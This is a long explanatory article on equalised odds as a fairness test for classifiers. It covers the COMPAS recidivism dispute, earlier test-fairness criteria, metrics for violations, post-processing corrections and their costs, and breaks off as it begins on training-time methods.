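# Equalised odds: equal error rates as a test of fairness, from classifiers to language models

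## What is being compared when a classifier is called biased?

Equalised odds is a test of fairness for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks, or defendants into those likely and unlikely to offend again. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as a way to measure discrimination in machine learning. Roughly, it requires a classifier to make mistakes at the same rates for every social group. There are other tests of fairness, and a classifier can pass one and fail another on the same data. Two people can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a program is biased, because they are comparing different pairs of numbers.

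### Labels, scores and groups

A bank, for example, may want to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its data on past borrowers show whether each one repaid or defaulted. This recorded outcome is the *label* (Y), which is treated as the truth. The classifier uses other facts, such as income and credit history, to produce a *prediction* (Ŷ) of the label. Usually it first computes a *score*, which rises with the estimated chance of a positive label (here, repayment), and then gives a positive prediction to anyone whose score is above a *threshold*. If the bank raises the threshold, it will lend to fewer people who default, but it will also turn away more people who would have repaid.

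"Positive" here means the category the classifier is looking for, which can be good or bad news for the person concerned. Hardt and colleagues often think of the positive label as the advantaged one, such as repaying a loan. In criminal justice, the positive label is usually a bad outcome, such as a new arrest. This difference causes a good deal of confusion, because a false positive in lending gives a loan to someone who will default, while a false positive in criminal justice may keep a harmless person in jail.

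The *protected attribute* (A) is the group characteristic, such as race or gender, across which one compares the classifier's behaviour. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members whose label is positive. If 90 per cent of borrowers in one group repay and 80 per cent in another do, those are the groups' base rates. One cannot tell from these figures alone why they differ, or whether whoever recorded the labels treated both groups alike.

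### Four cells and the rates they yield

One of the most debated data sets in the field comes from Broward County, Florida. The county used a risk score named COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by the company Northpointe, mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica compared the scores with what the defendants later did.

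For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to obtain scores for all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe describes 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The reporters set their threshold between 4 and 5, merging medium and high into a single "higher risk" category, because according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

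To label each defendant, the reporters matched names and dates of birth to criminal records. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found wrong matches in 3.75 per cent. They counted a defendant as having reoffended if a new arrest followed within two years; traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. An arrest is only a stand-in for an offence, since someone who commits a crime and is never caught counts as not having reoffended. After the reporters dropped defendants with less than two years of follow-up, 7,214 remained, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

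With two possible predictions and two possible labels, every defendant falls into one of four cells. Statisticians call the resulting table a *confusion matrix*. These are ProPublica's counts:

| Prediction and label | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended (true positive) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend (false positive) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended (false negative) | 532 | 461 |
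| Low risk, did not reoffend (true negative) | 990 | 1,139 |

Raw counts are hard to compare between groups of different sizes, so we use rates instead. The rates below all come from those eight numbers and differ mostly in their denominators.

| Rate | What it divides | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Reoffenders, out of everyone | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Higher-risk ratings, out of those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
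| True positive rate (TPR) | Higher-risk ratings, out of those who reoffended | 72% | 52% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Low-risk ratings, out of those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | Reoffenders, out of those with a higher-risk rating | 63% | 59% |

The FNR is one minus the TPR, so knowing one gives the other. Precision is also called *positive predictive value*.

The FPR is easy to confuse with the share of higher-risk ratings that turned out wrong, because both have the number of false positives as the numerator. For Black defendants, the FPR is 45 per cent (805 of the 1,795 who did not reoffend), while the share of higher-risk ratings that were wrong is 37 per cent (805 of 2,174). For white defendants, the figures are 23 and 41 per cent. Black defendants therefore fare worse on the first measure, but white defendants fare worse on the second. Careful writers have confused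 the two. When ProPublica answered its critics, it described the 45 per cent at one point as a share of Black defendants with higher-risk ratings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the FPR with the wrong denominator.

Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right, is of little help. By these counts it was 64 per cent for Black defendants and 67 per cent for white defendants, and these similar figures hide the fact that the two groups' errors tended in opposite directions. In *Intro to observational fairness criteria*, a university lecture, Hardt (2017) points out that an employer could reject qualified women, accept unqualified men, and still be equally accurate about both.

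Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important error in the files that ProPublica built for two-year recidivism. The counts still illustrate well how the rates behave, but they are less reliable as a measurement of what happened in Broward County.

### Rival ideas of fairness

The simplest proposal is to withhold the protected attribute from the classifier. Hardt and colleagues call this "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective, because other features usually allow a program to predict the attribute. COMPAS meets this standard. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article that made the Broward findings public, reports that Northpointe derives its scores from 137 questions, none of them about race. The questions do cover topics such as whether a parent ever went to jail. Tim Brennan, Northpointe's co-founder, told the reporters that it was difficult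 to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out makes the score less accurate.

*Demographic parity* requires the share of positive predictions to be equal across groups, whatever the labels. COMPAS fails this criterion because it put 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants in the higher-risk category. That does not settle whether COMPAS is unfair, and Hardt and colleagues make two objections to the criterion. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Second, when base rates differ, even a perfect classifier fails it. For example, a version of COMPAS that perfectly predicted who would be arrested in the Broward data would have rated 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per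 cent of white defendants higher risk.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define *calibration within groups* for scores that are probabilities. Among people given the same score, the share with a positive label should match that score in every group. If a hundred Black and a hundred white defendants all receive a score of 0.6, about sixty of each should reoffend. If 0.6 instead meant a 70 per cent chance for one group and a 50 per cent chance for the other, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two people with identical scores differently according to race, which a risk score should make unnecessary.

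COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so we can require only that a given score correspond to the same reoffending rate in each group, which is a looser condition. Equal precision is looser still, because it pools everyone above the threshold.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published on 23 May 2016, based its charge of bias on error rates. Of the defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants had received a higher-risk rating, against 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Of those who did reoffend, 47.7 per cent of white defendants had received a low-risk rating, against 28.0 per cent of Black defendants. ProPublica found a similar gap in the separate COMPAS score for violent crime, where the false positive rate was 38 per cent for Black defendants and 18 per cent for white defendants.

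Northpointe answered in a 37-page critique that its test was unbiased because a higher-risk rating was about equally predictive for both races. According to ProPublica, the company also argued that the error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". This second argument has some merit. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so an error rate calculated only among people who will not reoffend describes a group the judge cannot identify.

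Support came from researchers who said that they were not advocating for COMPAS. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder published in September 2016, took ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants and worked out how often people in each risk band were arrested again:

| Risk band | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
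| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Black and white defendants in the same score band reoffended at similar rates. Where the rates differed, Black defendants were more likely to reoffend, so on this reading the score did not exaggerate their risk relative to that of white defendants.

Both sides used the same confusion matrix. ProPublica started from the label and asked what prediction people had received, which is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A) for false positives and P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A) for false negatives. Its opponents started from the prediction and asked what label followed, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ, A). *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) writes out the two comparisons in much this way. Both calculations include the 805 Black defendants who had a higher-risk rating and no new arrest. ProPublica compared them with the 990 who also had no new arrest but had a low rating, while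 Northpointe compared them with the 1,369 who had the same rating and did reoffend. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. Neither comparison requires knowing how COMPAS calculates its ratings, which Northpointe does not disclose.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved the same year that an imperfect score cannot satisfy both sides exactly when base rates differ as these do. But the score was only approximately "equally predictive". In the data that *Machine Bias* and its critics examined, precision was 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds this difference statistically significant, though it is small compared with the gaps of about twenty points in the error rates.

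Several objections to ProPublica's study concerned its design. Northpointe complained that merging the medium and high bands inflated the false positive rate. Merging them does raise the rate, since a lower threshold catches more people, but the racial disparity was larger when the reporters counted only the high band as positive. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as their white counterparts to be flagged, according to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, compared with nearly twice as likely when both bands counted. Flores and colleagues objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica had tested them on people awaiting trial. This seems a better argument against Broward County's use of the score than against the finding, because the county was scoring people before trial and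 the errors affected them.

ProPublica also reported a regression meant to answer the complaint that it had ignored the difference in base rates. With age, gender, criminal history and later reoffending held constant, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. (The match with the 45 per cent false positive rate is a coincidence.) This is some evidence that the disparity does not come from differences in reoffending alone. It does not show that race causes the higher scores, because the questionnaire covers much that the regression leaves out, including education and employment.

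The *Stanford Encyclopedia* credits the controversy with starting the literature on algorithmic fairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that ProPublica and Northpointe were both right, which is true of their arithmetic, but people still disagree about whether unequal false positive rates should be called bias. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson said in 2018 that they do not measure racial bias as she defined it, and that most other researchers do not use them for that purpose either. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes her on this point and also argues that reducing false positives need not increase false negatives.

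## What does equalised odds require?

Hardt and colleagues published their definition in October 2016, five months after *Machine Bias*. A classifier satisfies *equalised odds* if its prediction Ŷ is independent of the protected attribute A, conditional on the label Y. If you know whether someone repaid a loan, learning their group should not help you guess what the classifier predicted about them. The groups can still get different predictions overall, as long as the difference comes entirely from their different repayment rates.

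When the label and the prediction can each take only two values, this comes down to two equations:

- P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)
- P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1)

The upper equation requires equal true positive rates across groups, and the lower one requires equal false positive rates. COMPAS violates both, with a gap of about twenty percentage points in each rate. The definition also applies to more than two groups and to labels with many categories.

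*Equal opportunity* keeps only the upper equation. Hardt and colleagues intended it for cases where the positive label is the advantaged one. In lending, for example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting it in every group, whatever happens to people who would default. It suits criminal justice badly, because it would only ensure that the score flags future offenders at equal rates across groups. Someone worried about jailing harmless people would instead keep the lower equation, which Hardt calls "false positive parity" in his lecture. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) counted 90 uses of equal opportunity and 52 of equalised odds.

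### A worked example

Suppose an employer has 200 blue applicants, of whom 100 are qualified, and 200 green applicants, of whom 40 are qualified. In each group, its classifier accepts 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones.

| Applicants accepted | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 80 of 100 | 32 of 40 |
| Unqualified | 10 of 100 | 16 of 160 |
| All | 90 of 200 (45%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |

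The classifier satisfies equalised odds, yet it accepts blue applicants at nearly twice the rate of green ones. Precision also differs, since a ninth of the accepted blue applicants are unqualified, compared with a third of the accepted green ones. Overall accuracy is 85 per cent for blue applicants and 88 per cent for green. Equalised odds makes accuracy equal across groups only for qualified and unqualified people taken separately, although Hardt and colleagues write that their criterion makes accuracy equally high in all groups.

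Demographic parity would forbid this result. To accept 45 per cent of each group, the employer would have to accept 90 green applicants, at least 50 of whom would be unqualified. A perfect classifier would also fail demographic parity here, but it satisfies equalised odds because its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0 in both groups. Hardt and colleagues count this as a main advantage of their criterion.

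Equalised odds also rules out choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. An employer who accepted 40 qualified blue applicants and 40 unqualified green ones would satisfy demographic parity, at 20 per cent of each group. But the TPR would be 40 per cent for blue applicants and zero for green ones, and the FPR would be zero for blue and 25 per cent for green. The classifier in the table meets equalised odds but fails demographic parity, so Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a widely used open-source toolkit, is wrong to describe equalised odds as the stricter criterion. Neither criterion implies the other unless base rates are equal or the predictions carry no information about the label.

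A useless classifier can also satisfy equalised odds. If the employer rejects everyone or chooses by lottery, the error rates are the same in both groups. Equalised odds only compares how well a classifier works for different groups, so evaluators need to check separately whether it predicts well for either group.

### Who bears the cost of uncertainty

Hardt and colleagues also argue that their criterion gives decision makers a better incentive. Suppose a lender has little data on a small group and cannot tell its good borrowers from its bad ones. If the lender cares only about profit, it may turn most of the group away, and good borrowers will be refused because the lender knows too little about them. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share of good borrowers in this group as in every other. Since it cannot pick them out, it will also have to approve many bad borrowers,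 and it will lose money when they default. These losses give the lender a reason to collect more data or find features that predict repayment more directly, which the applicants cannot do themselves.

Full equalised odds makes the incentive stronger. The lender can no longer solve its problem by approving extra defaulters in the group it understands poorly, because the FPRs have to match too. It therefore cannot use its better accuracy on other groups until it has improved its accuracy on this one. This argument seems most persuasive where the decision maker loses money by making mistakes and has the means to make fewer. It is less clear that a county court would have the same incentive, since a bad risk score mostly harms defendants and the public.

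### Scores and their ROC curves

Hardt and colleagues also define the criterion for the score itself. A score R satisfies equalised odds if it is independent of A given Y. This means that good borrowers have the same distribution of scores in every group, and so do bad borrowers. Any single threshold applied to every group will then yield a classifier that satisfies equalised odds.

We can check this by drawing an *ROC curve* for each group, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The score satisfies equalised odds exactly when every threshold puts all the groups at the same point.

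A score can violate equalised odds even when every group has the same ROC curve. If a score satisfies equalised odds and we add ten points for every member of one group, that group's curve stays the same, because the score still ranks its members in the same order. But a threshold of 60 now selects the members of that group whom a threshold of 50 selected before, so the group has a higher TPR and a higher FPR than the others. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" but not "identical". Using a different threshold for each group can repair such a score, and this is the simplest case of their post-processing method.

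A classifier can also satisfy equalised odds when the score behind it does not. This happens if the two groups' ROC curves cross and the threshold corresponds to the crossing point in both groups. A finding that a classifier satisfies equalised odds therefore applies only to the threshold tested, and anyone who changes the threshold has to test again.

### An oblivious test

Hardt and colleagues call a test *oblivious* if it depends only on the joint distribution of Y, A and Ŷ (or of Y, A and the score). For a binary classifier and two groups, such a test uses only the eight counts in the two groups' confusion matrices. Equalised odds, demographic parity and equal precision are all oblivious.

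This makes the test easy to apply from outside, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, and an auditor does not have to argue about whether a question on parental imprisonment is legitimate. But very different processes can produce the same eight numbers, and an oblivious test ignores which features the model uses and why the groups' labels differ. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations that seem to call for different verdicts but that no oblivious test can tell apart. They conclude that neither meeting nor violating their criterion proves whether a classifier is fair, and they want people to use it to find problems that need a closer look.

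The test also takes the label as given. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a classifier's error rates can be equal when measured against arrests but unequal when measured against crimes. Hardt and colleagues advise users to choose a reliable target variable, and say that its measurement may be biased.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers in educational testing had worked out much of this by 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the work to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to question whether entrance and employment tests discriminated by race. In this literature, the score is a test result and the label is what the test is meant to predict, such as later college grades.

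In the late 1960s, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed that a test is biased against a group if predictions from a common regression line are consistently too low for its members. Like Northpointe later, she started from the score and looked at the outcome. When she compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges, she found little evidence of bias. Critics objected that her criterion did not account for the different false positive and false negative rates that arise when base rates differ.

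One of them, Robert Thorndike, proposed in 1971 that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same for each group. In the example above, this ratio is 0.9 for blue applicants (90 accepted, 100 qualified) and 1.2 for green ones (48 accepted, 40 qualified), so a classifier can satisfy equalised odds but fail Thorndike's test.

Richard Darlington put these ideas into a common form the same year, using correlations, and added a criterion close to equalised odds: once one holds the outcome constant, group membership and test score should be uncorrelated. Writing ρ for a correlation, this requires ρ(A, R) = ρ(A, Y) × ρ(R, Y). Cleary's criterion becomes ρ(A, R) = ρ(A, Y) ÷ ρ(R, Y), and Thorndike's becomes ρ(A, R) = ρ(A, Y). Suppose that group and outcome have a correlation of 0.2, and score and outcome a correlation of 0.5. A fair score should then have a correlation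 with group of 0.4 according to Cleary, 0.2 according to Thorndike and 0.1 according to Darlington's new criterion. As the test gets worse at predicting the outcome, Cleary's figure rises and Darlington's falls. They agree only if the test predicts perfectly or if group and outcome are uncorrelated. (Darlington's criterion is equivalent to equalised odds for a score only when the variables follow a multivariate normal distribution, since in general two variables can be uncorrelated without being independent.)

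In 1973 Nancy Cole defined fairness as equal true positive rates, which is now called equal opportunity. Petersen and Novick added equal true negative rates in 1976, which gives equalised odds for binary decisions. They did not recommend this criterion, and they thought it could hold only if base rates were also equal. Hutchinson and Mitchell identify this as an error. The blue and green applicants, with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, are a counterexample.

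Work on such definitions seems to have stopped soon afterwards. Several of the researchers had come to think that the choice between criteria depended on values, which could not be derived from statistics. Looking back in 2001, Cole called the results disappointing and wrote that no statistic had emerged that could determine whether a test question was fair.

Two independent papers reintroduced equal error rates as a test of fairness in 2016. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) called unequal error rates *disparate mistreatment*. Their term covers five rates: the FPR, the FNR, the overall error rate, and the shares of positive and of negative predictions that turn out wrong. Which of these should be equal depends on the application. They suggest equalising the FPR for pretrial detention, because jailing an innocent person is worse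 than releasing a guilty one, and the FNR for loans.

They illustrate the idea with three imaginary classifiers that decide which pedestrians the police should stop and search for weapons. The pedestrians are three men and three women, and two people of each sex are armed. One classifier stops two men and two women, which satisfies demographic parity. But both of those men are armed and only one of the women is, and the classifier lets the other armed woman go. Another classifier has the same error rates for both sexes and so avoids disparate mistreatment. For each sex, it stops the one unarmed person and misses one of the two armed people.

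Several other terms mean roughly the same thing as equalised odds. *Equalized odds*, a help page for the R statistics package yardstick, gives "disparate mistreatment" as a synonym, although Zafar and colleagues meant something broader by it. Alexandra Chouldechova uses the term "error rate balance", according to *Fairness Metrics* (2020).

### How large is a violation?

Error rates measured on real data are almost never exactly equal across groups, so in practice we need to measure how far a classifier is from equalised odds. This distance has two parts, a gap in the TPR and a gap in the FPR, and researchers have combined them in several ways.

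Fairlearn, yardstick and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) report the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps. With more than two groups, Fairlearn uses the difference between the highest and lowest rates. IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) offers an "average odds difference", the mean of the two signed gaps, and the 2022 survey of bias mitigation gives their sum. Fairlearn also has a ratio version, which divides the lowest rate by the highest for TPR and FPR separately and by default returns the smaller result.

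The table shows these measures for the COMPAS counts and for an invented classifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 for one group, and a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3 for the other.

| Measure | COMPAS | Invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gap | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Average gap, ignoring signs | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Average gap, keeping signs | 0.21 | 0 |
| Sum of gaps, keeping signs | 0.41 | 0 |
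| Smaller ratio | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The invented classifier is worse for one group: it rejects that group's qualified members more often and accepts its unqualified members more often. The signed average is still zero, because the gaps have opposite signs and cancel. AIF360's documentation states that a value of zero indicates equality of odds, which is wrong in a case like this. The signed average does detect a general tendency to give one group more positive predictions, as happened with COMPAS. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) uses it for that purpose alongside the TPR gap. If both are zero, the FPR gap must be zero too. Another AIF360 function, "average odds error", ignores the signs. In the discussion of a Fairlearn code change, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, a developer was surprised that AIF360 let the gaps cancel, since the point of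 using two rates was to keep them separate. Another participant advised people to calculate the FPR and FNR separately, which seems best whenever there is room for more than one number.

Differences and ratios can also lead to different conclusions. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an FPR of 0.02 for Black defendants and 0.01 for white defendants. The difference of 0.01 looks negligible, but the ratio is 0.5, and Black defendants are twice as likely to face a false alarm. If the ratio is the smaller rate divided by the larger, its shortfall from 1 equals the difference divided by the larger rate. Since no rate exceeds 1, the shortfall is always at least as big as the difference. A limit on the shortfall therefore limits the difference too, but a small difference can still come with a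 ratio far from 1.

Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. They asked five sets of authors why they had used differences in training, and all five said that earlier papers had done so. Yeh and colleagues' mathematics is right, but ratios also have a drawback, because they depend on which rate one picks. TPRs of 0.99 and 0.98 have a ratio of 0.99, while the FNRs for the same predictions, 0.01 and 0.02, have a ratio of 0.5. The difference is 0.01 in both cases. The choice of rate varies in practice. Fairlearn's ratio uses the TPR, while *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) defines equalised odds with ratios of the FPR and FNR.

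Any of these figures can be mostly noise when groups are small. Fairlearn's guide demonstrates its function on 18 made-up people in three groups and gets a difference of 1.0, the largest possible, because the FPR is two out of two in one group and zero out of one in another.

For scores, some researchers use ABROCA (Absolute Between-ROC Area), the area between two groups' ROC curves. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes it as taking all thresholds into account. However, ABROCA compares the shapes of the curves, not the thresholds that produce each point, so the score that gives one group ten extra points would still get a perfect result.

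The abbreviation "EOD" is especially easy to misread because papers define it differently. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* it means the larger of the two gaps, which for COMPAS is 0.21. Yu and colleagues use it for "equal opportunity difference", the TPR gap alone, which is 0.20. *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it in words as the TPR gap but gives a formula that adds the FPR gap, which would make it 0.41.

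## How can a classifier be made to meet it, and at what cost?

Hardt and colleagues apply their criterion after training, by changing some of the model's outputs without changing the model itself. This is called *post-processing*. Setting it up requires knowing how often each combination of label, prediction and group occurs in past data. After that, the method needs only the model's output for each new person and the person's group. A bank can therefore correct a score that it bought from another company and cannot inspect, if it is allowed to record and use its applicants' race or gender.

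### Correcting yes-or-no predictions

Suppose a classifier has an FPR of 0.1 and a TPR of 0.8 for group 0, and an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 0.7 for group 1. It serves group 1 worse on both counts. Someone who knows only the prediction and the group has few ways to change this. For each group they can choose a probability *p* of leaving a positive prediction positive, and a probability *q* of turning a negative prediction into a positive one. The group's rates then become:

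- new FPR = *p* × FPR + *q* × (1 − FPR)
- new TPR = *p* × TPR + *q* × (1 − TPR)

With *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, group 0 stays at its original point. Setting both to 0 rejects everyone and gives the point (0, 0), and setting both to 1 accepts everyone and gives (1, 1). With *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, every prediction flips, which puts group 0 at (0.9, 0.2). If we plot the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical one, these four points are the corners of a parallelogram. We can reach every point in the parallelogram, and no others, by varying *p* and *q*.

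Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie where their parallelograms overlap. In this example, group 1's parallelogram lies entirely inside group 0's, because adding noise can always make a better classifier behave like a worse one. Within the overlap, the decision maker wants the point with the lowest expected loss, given how bad each type of error is. The loss and the constraints are all linear in the four probabilities (*p* and *q* for each group), so finding this point is a *linear program*, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

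If half of each group has a positive label and both kinds of error cost the same, the best common point is the one where group 1 already is. Group 1's predictions stay the same, and for group 0 we solve:

- 0.1*p* + 0.9*q* = 0.3
- 0.8*p* + 0.2*q* = 0.7

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.81 and *q* ≈ 0.24. The corrected classifier keeps about 81 per cent of group 0's positive predictions and turns about 24 per cent of its negative ones positive, picking the people at random. If group 0 consists of 1,000 job applicants, this is what happens to them:

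| Group 0 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted | 400 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 50 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Wrong predictions | 150 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |

The number of errors in group 0 doubles, and nobody in group 1 gets a better prediction than before.

The solution also depends on the base rate. If fewer than 30 per cent of all applicants were qualified, the linear program would reject everyone. Rejecting everyone also satisfies equalised odds, and it would produce fewer errors than the common point, where 30 per cent of predictions are wrong.

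### Thresholds for a score

A score can be corrected in more ways than a yes-or-no prediction. Each threshold puts a group at one point on its ROC curve, and if the groups' curves cross at a useful point, a separate threshold for each group is enough to equalise their error rates. Often the curves cross only at their two ends or where the error rates are bad.

Hardt and colleagues then choose two thresholds for a group, accept everyone above the higher one, reject everyone below the lower one, and accept people in between at random with a fixed probability. This puts the group on the straight line between two points of its curve, so varying the thresholds and the probability can place it anywhere between its curve and the diagonal. The common point cannot lie above any group's curve, so the best available trade-offs are those of whichever group has the lowest curve at that point, and the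 other groups have to be moved below their own curves to match it.

Equal opportunity needs no randomness here, because only the TPRs have to match. As the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, a group's TPR rises from 0 to 1. If the curve has no jumps, the TPR passes through every value in between, so each group has a threshold that gives it a TPR of, say, 0.7. The decision maker only has to search for the best common TPR.

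A yes-or-no classifier has no threshold to move, so some of its decisions must still be changed at random, even for equal opportunity. In the example above, with groups of equal size, the solution with the fewest errors is to reject at random one in eight of the people in group 0 whom the classifier accepted. This lowers the group's TPR to 0.7 and its FPR to just under 0.09. About 19 per cent of its predictions are then wrong, compared with 30 per cent under equalised odds.

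### How close to the best possible?

Hardt and colleagues prove that post-processing can be optimal if the score is good enough. Their ideal score is the *Bayes optimal regressor*, R*(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a], which is the true probability of a positive label given a person's features X and group A. For any loss function, a predictor derived only from R* and A can satisfy equalised odds with a loss no higher than that of any other predictor that satisfies it, including those that use all the features. This is possible because the features give no further information about the label once the true probability is known.

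Real scores only approximate R*. If R̂ is such a score, Ŷ a suitable equalised odds predictor derived from it, and Y* the best possible one, then for a bounded loss ℓ

E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y)] ≤ E[ℓ(Y*, Y)] + 2√2 · d(R̂, R*).

Within each combination of group and label, the share of people whose R̂ exceeds a threshold t may differ from the share whose R* does. The distance d is the largest such difference across all combinations and thresholds. If d is 0.01 and the loss is the error rate, the derived predictor's error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points above the lowest that equalised odds allows.

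The guarantee is only relative to other classifiers that satisfy the criterion. Hardt and colleagues warn that the corrected classifier may still be poor, and much worse than the original. They advise improving the features and collecting more data first, and post-processing only when that is no longer an option.

### The credit-score study

To estimate the cost, Hardt and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 2003 TransRisk credit scores, which range from 300 to 850. They counted a person as defaulting if any of the person's accounts went unpaid for 90 days or more during the next 18 to 24 months. They compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people.

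"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" models a lender that makes money on a borrower only if the chance of repayment is above 82 per cent, which is roughly the chance at a credit score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. For this lender, a loan to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much (82/18) as turning away a good borrower. The paper then calculates the highest profit the lender could make under different rules.

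| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group has its most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Equal approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

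The race-blind rule costs the lender almost nothing, but Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify under it than white or Asian people who would have. Equal opportunity removes that gap and costs 7.2 per cent of the profit. Equalised odds costs 19.8 per cent, mainly because the score predicted default best for white borrowers. Under equal opportunity the lender can still use that accuracy, but under equalised odds it has to classify every group as badly as the one it classifies worst. The lender is also more cautious under equalised odds, so people in every group who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

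These percentages apply to an imaginary lender. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account because this made the difference between equalised odds and equal opportunity easier to see. At the same cut-off, the chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2 per cent. The order of the rules seems more informative than the exact figures.

### Levelling down

Group 0 in the worked example illustrates what philosophers call the *levelling down objection* to egalitarianism, which is that one can achieve equality by making the better-off worse off, without helping anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many methods for making classifiers fair do this, because they measure fairness only by the gap between groups. For example, a hospital could close a gap in cancer screening by missing more tumours in the group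 it diagnoses best. Mittelstadt and his colleagues think levelling down harms people needlessly, fails to show them equal concern, and wastes a chance to help the groups that fairness research set out to help.

They propose *minimum rate constraints*, which set a floor that every group has to reach. In the worked example, a TPR floor of 0.8 would require no change for group 0. Raising group 1 to the floor without a better model would mean accepting a third of the people in that group whom the classifier rejected, which would increase the group's FPR from 0.30 to 0.53. This may be worthwhile in cancer screening, where a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary scan. But group 1 would get more false alarms along with its higher TPR, because changing a threshold or flipping predictions cannot make a model more accurate.

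Hardt and colleagues reply with the incentive argument from the previous section. If the employer in the example raised its accuracy for group 1 to the level of group 0, it could stop degrading group 0's predictions and would halve its errors in both groups.

This reply has two difficulties. First, improvement is not always possible. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) point out in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that the available data may not be predictive enough for some groups. Second, Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when better data are no longer an option, and at that stage the incentive can no longer lead to better data. The argument therefore works better for a regulator who announces the requirement in advance than for a developer deciding what to do with a finished model.

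Levelling down can also help someone when places are limited. If an employer can interview only twenty people, wrongly rejecting an applicant from one group frees a place for someone from another. Weerts and colleagues contrast this with disease detection, where a missed diagnosis in one group does not help patients in the other.

### Building the criterion into training

Some of the loss in accuracy comes from correcting the model only after training, and a developer can avoid that part by taking the criterion into account during training. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows how large the avoidable loss can be. In its example, a single feature X, the group A and the label Y each take the values 0 and 1. Half of all labels are positive, A matches the label 95 per cent of the time, and X matches it 90 per cent of the time.

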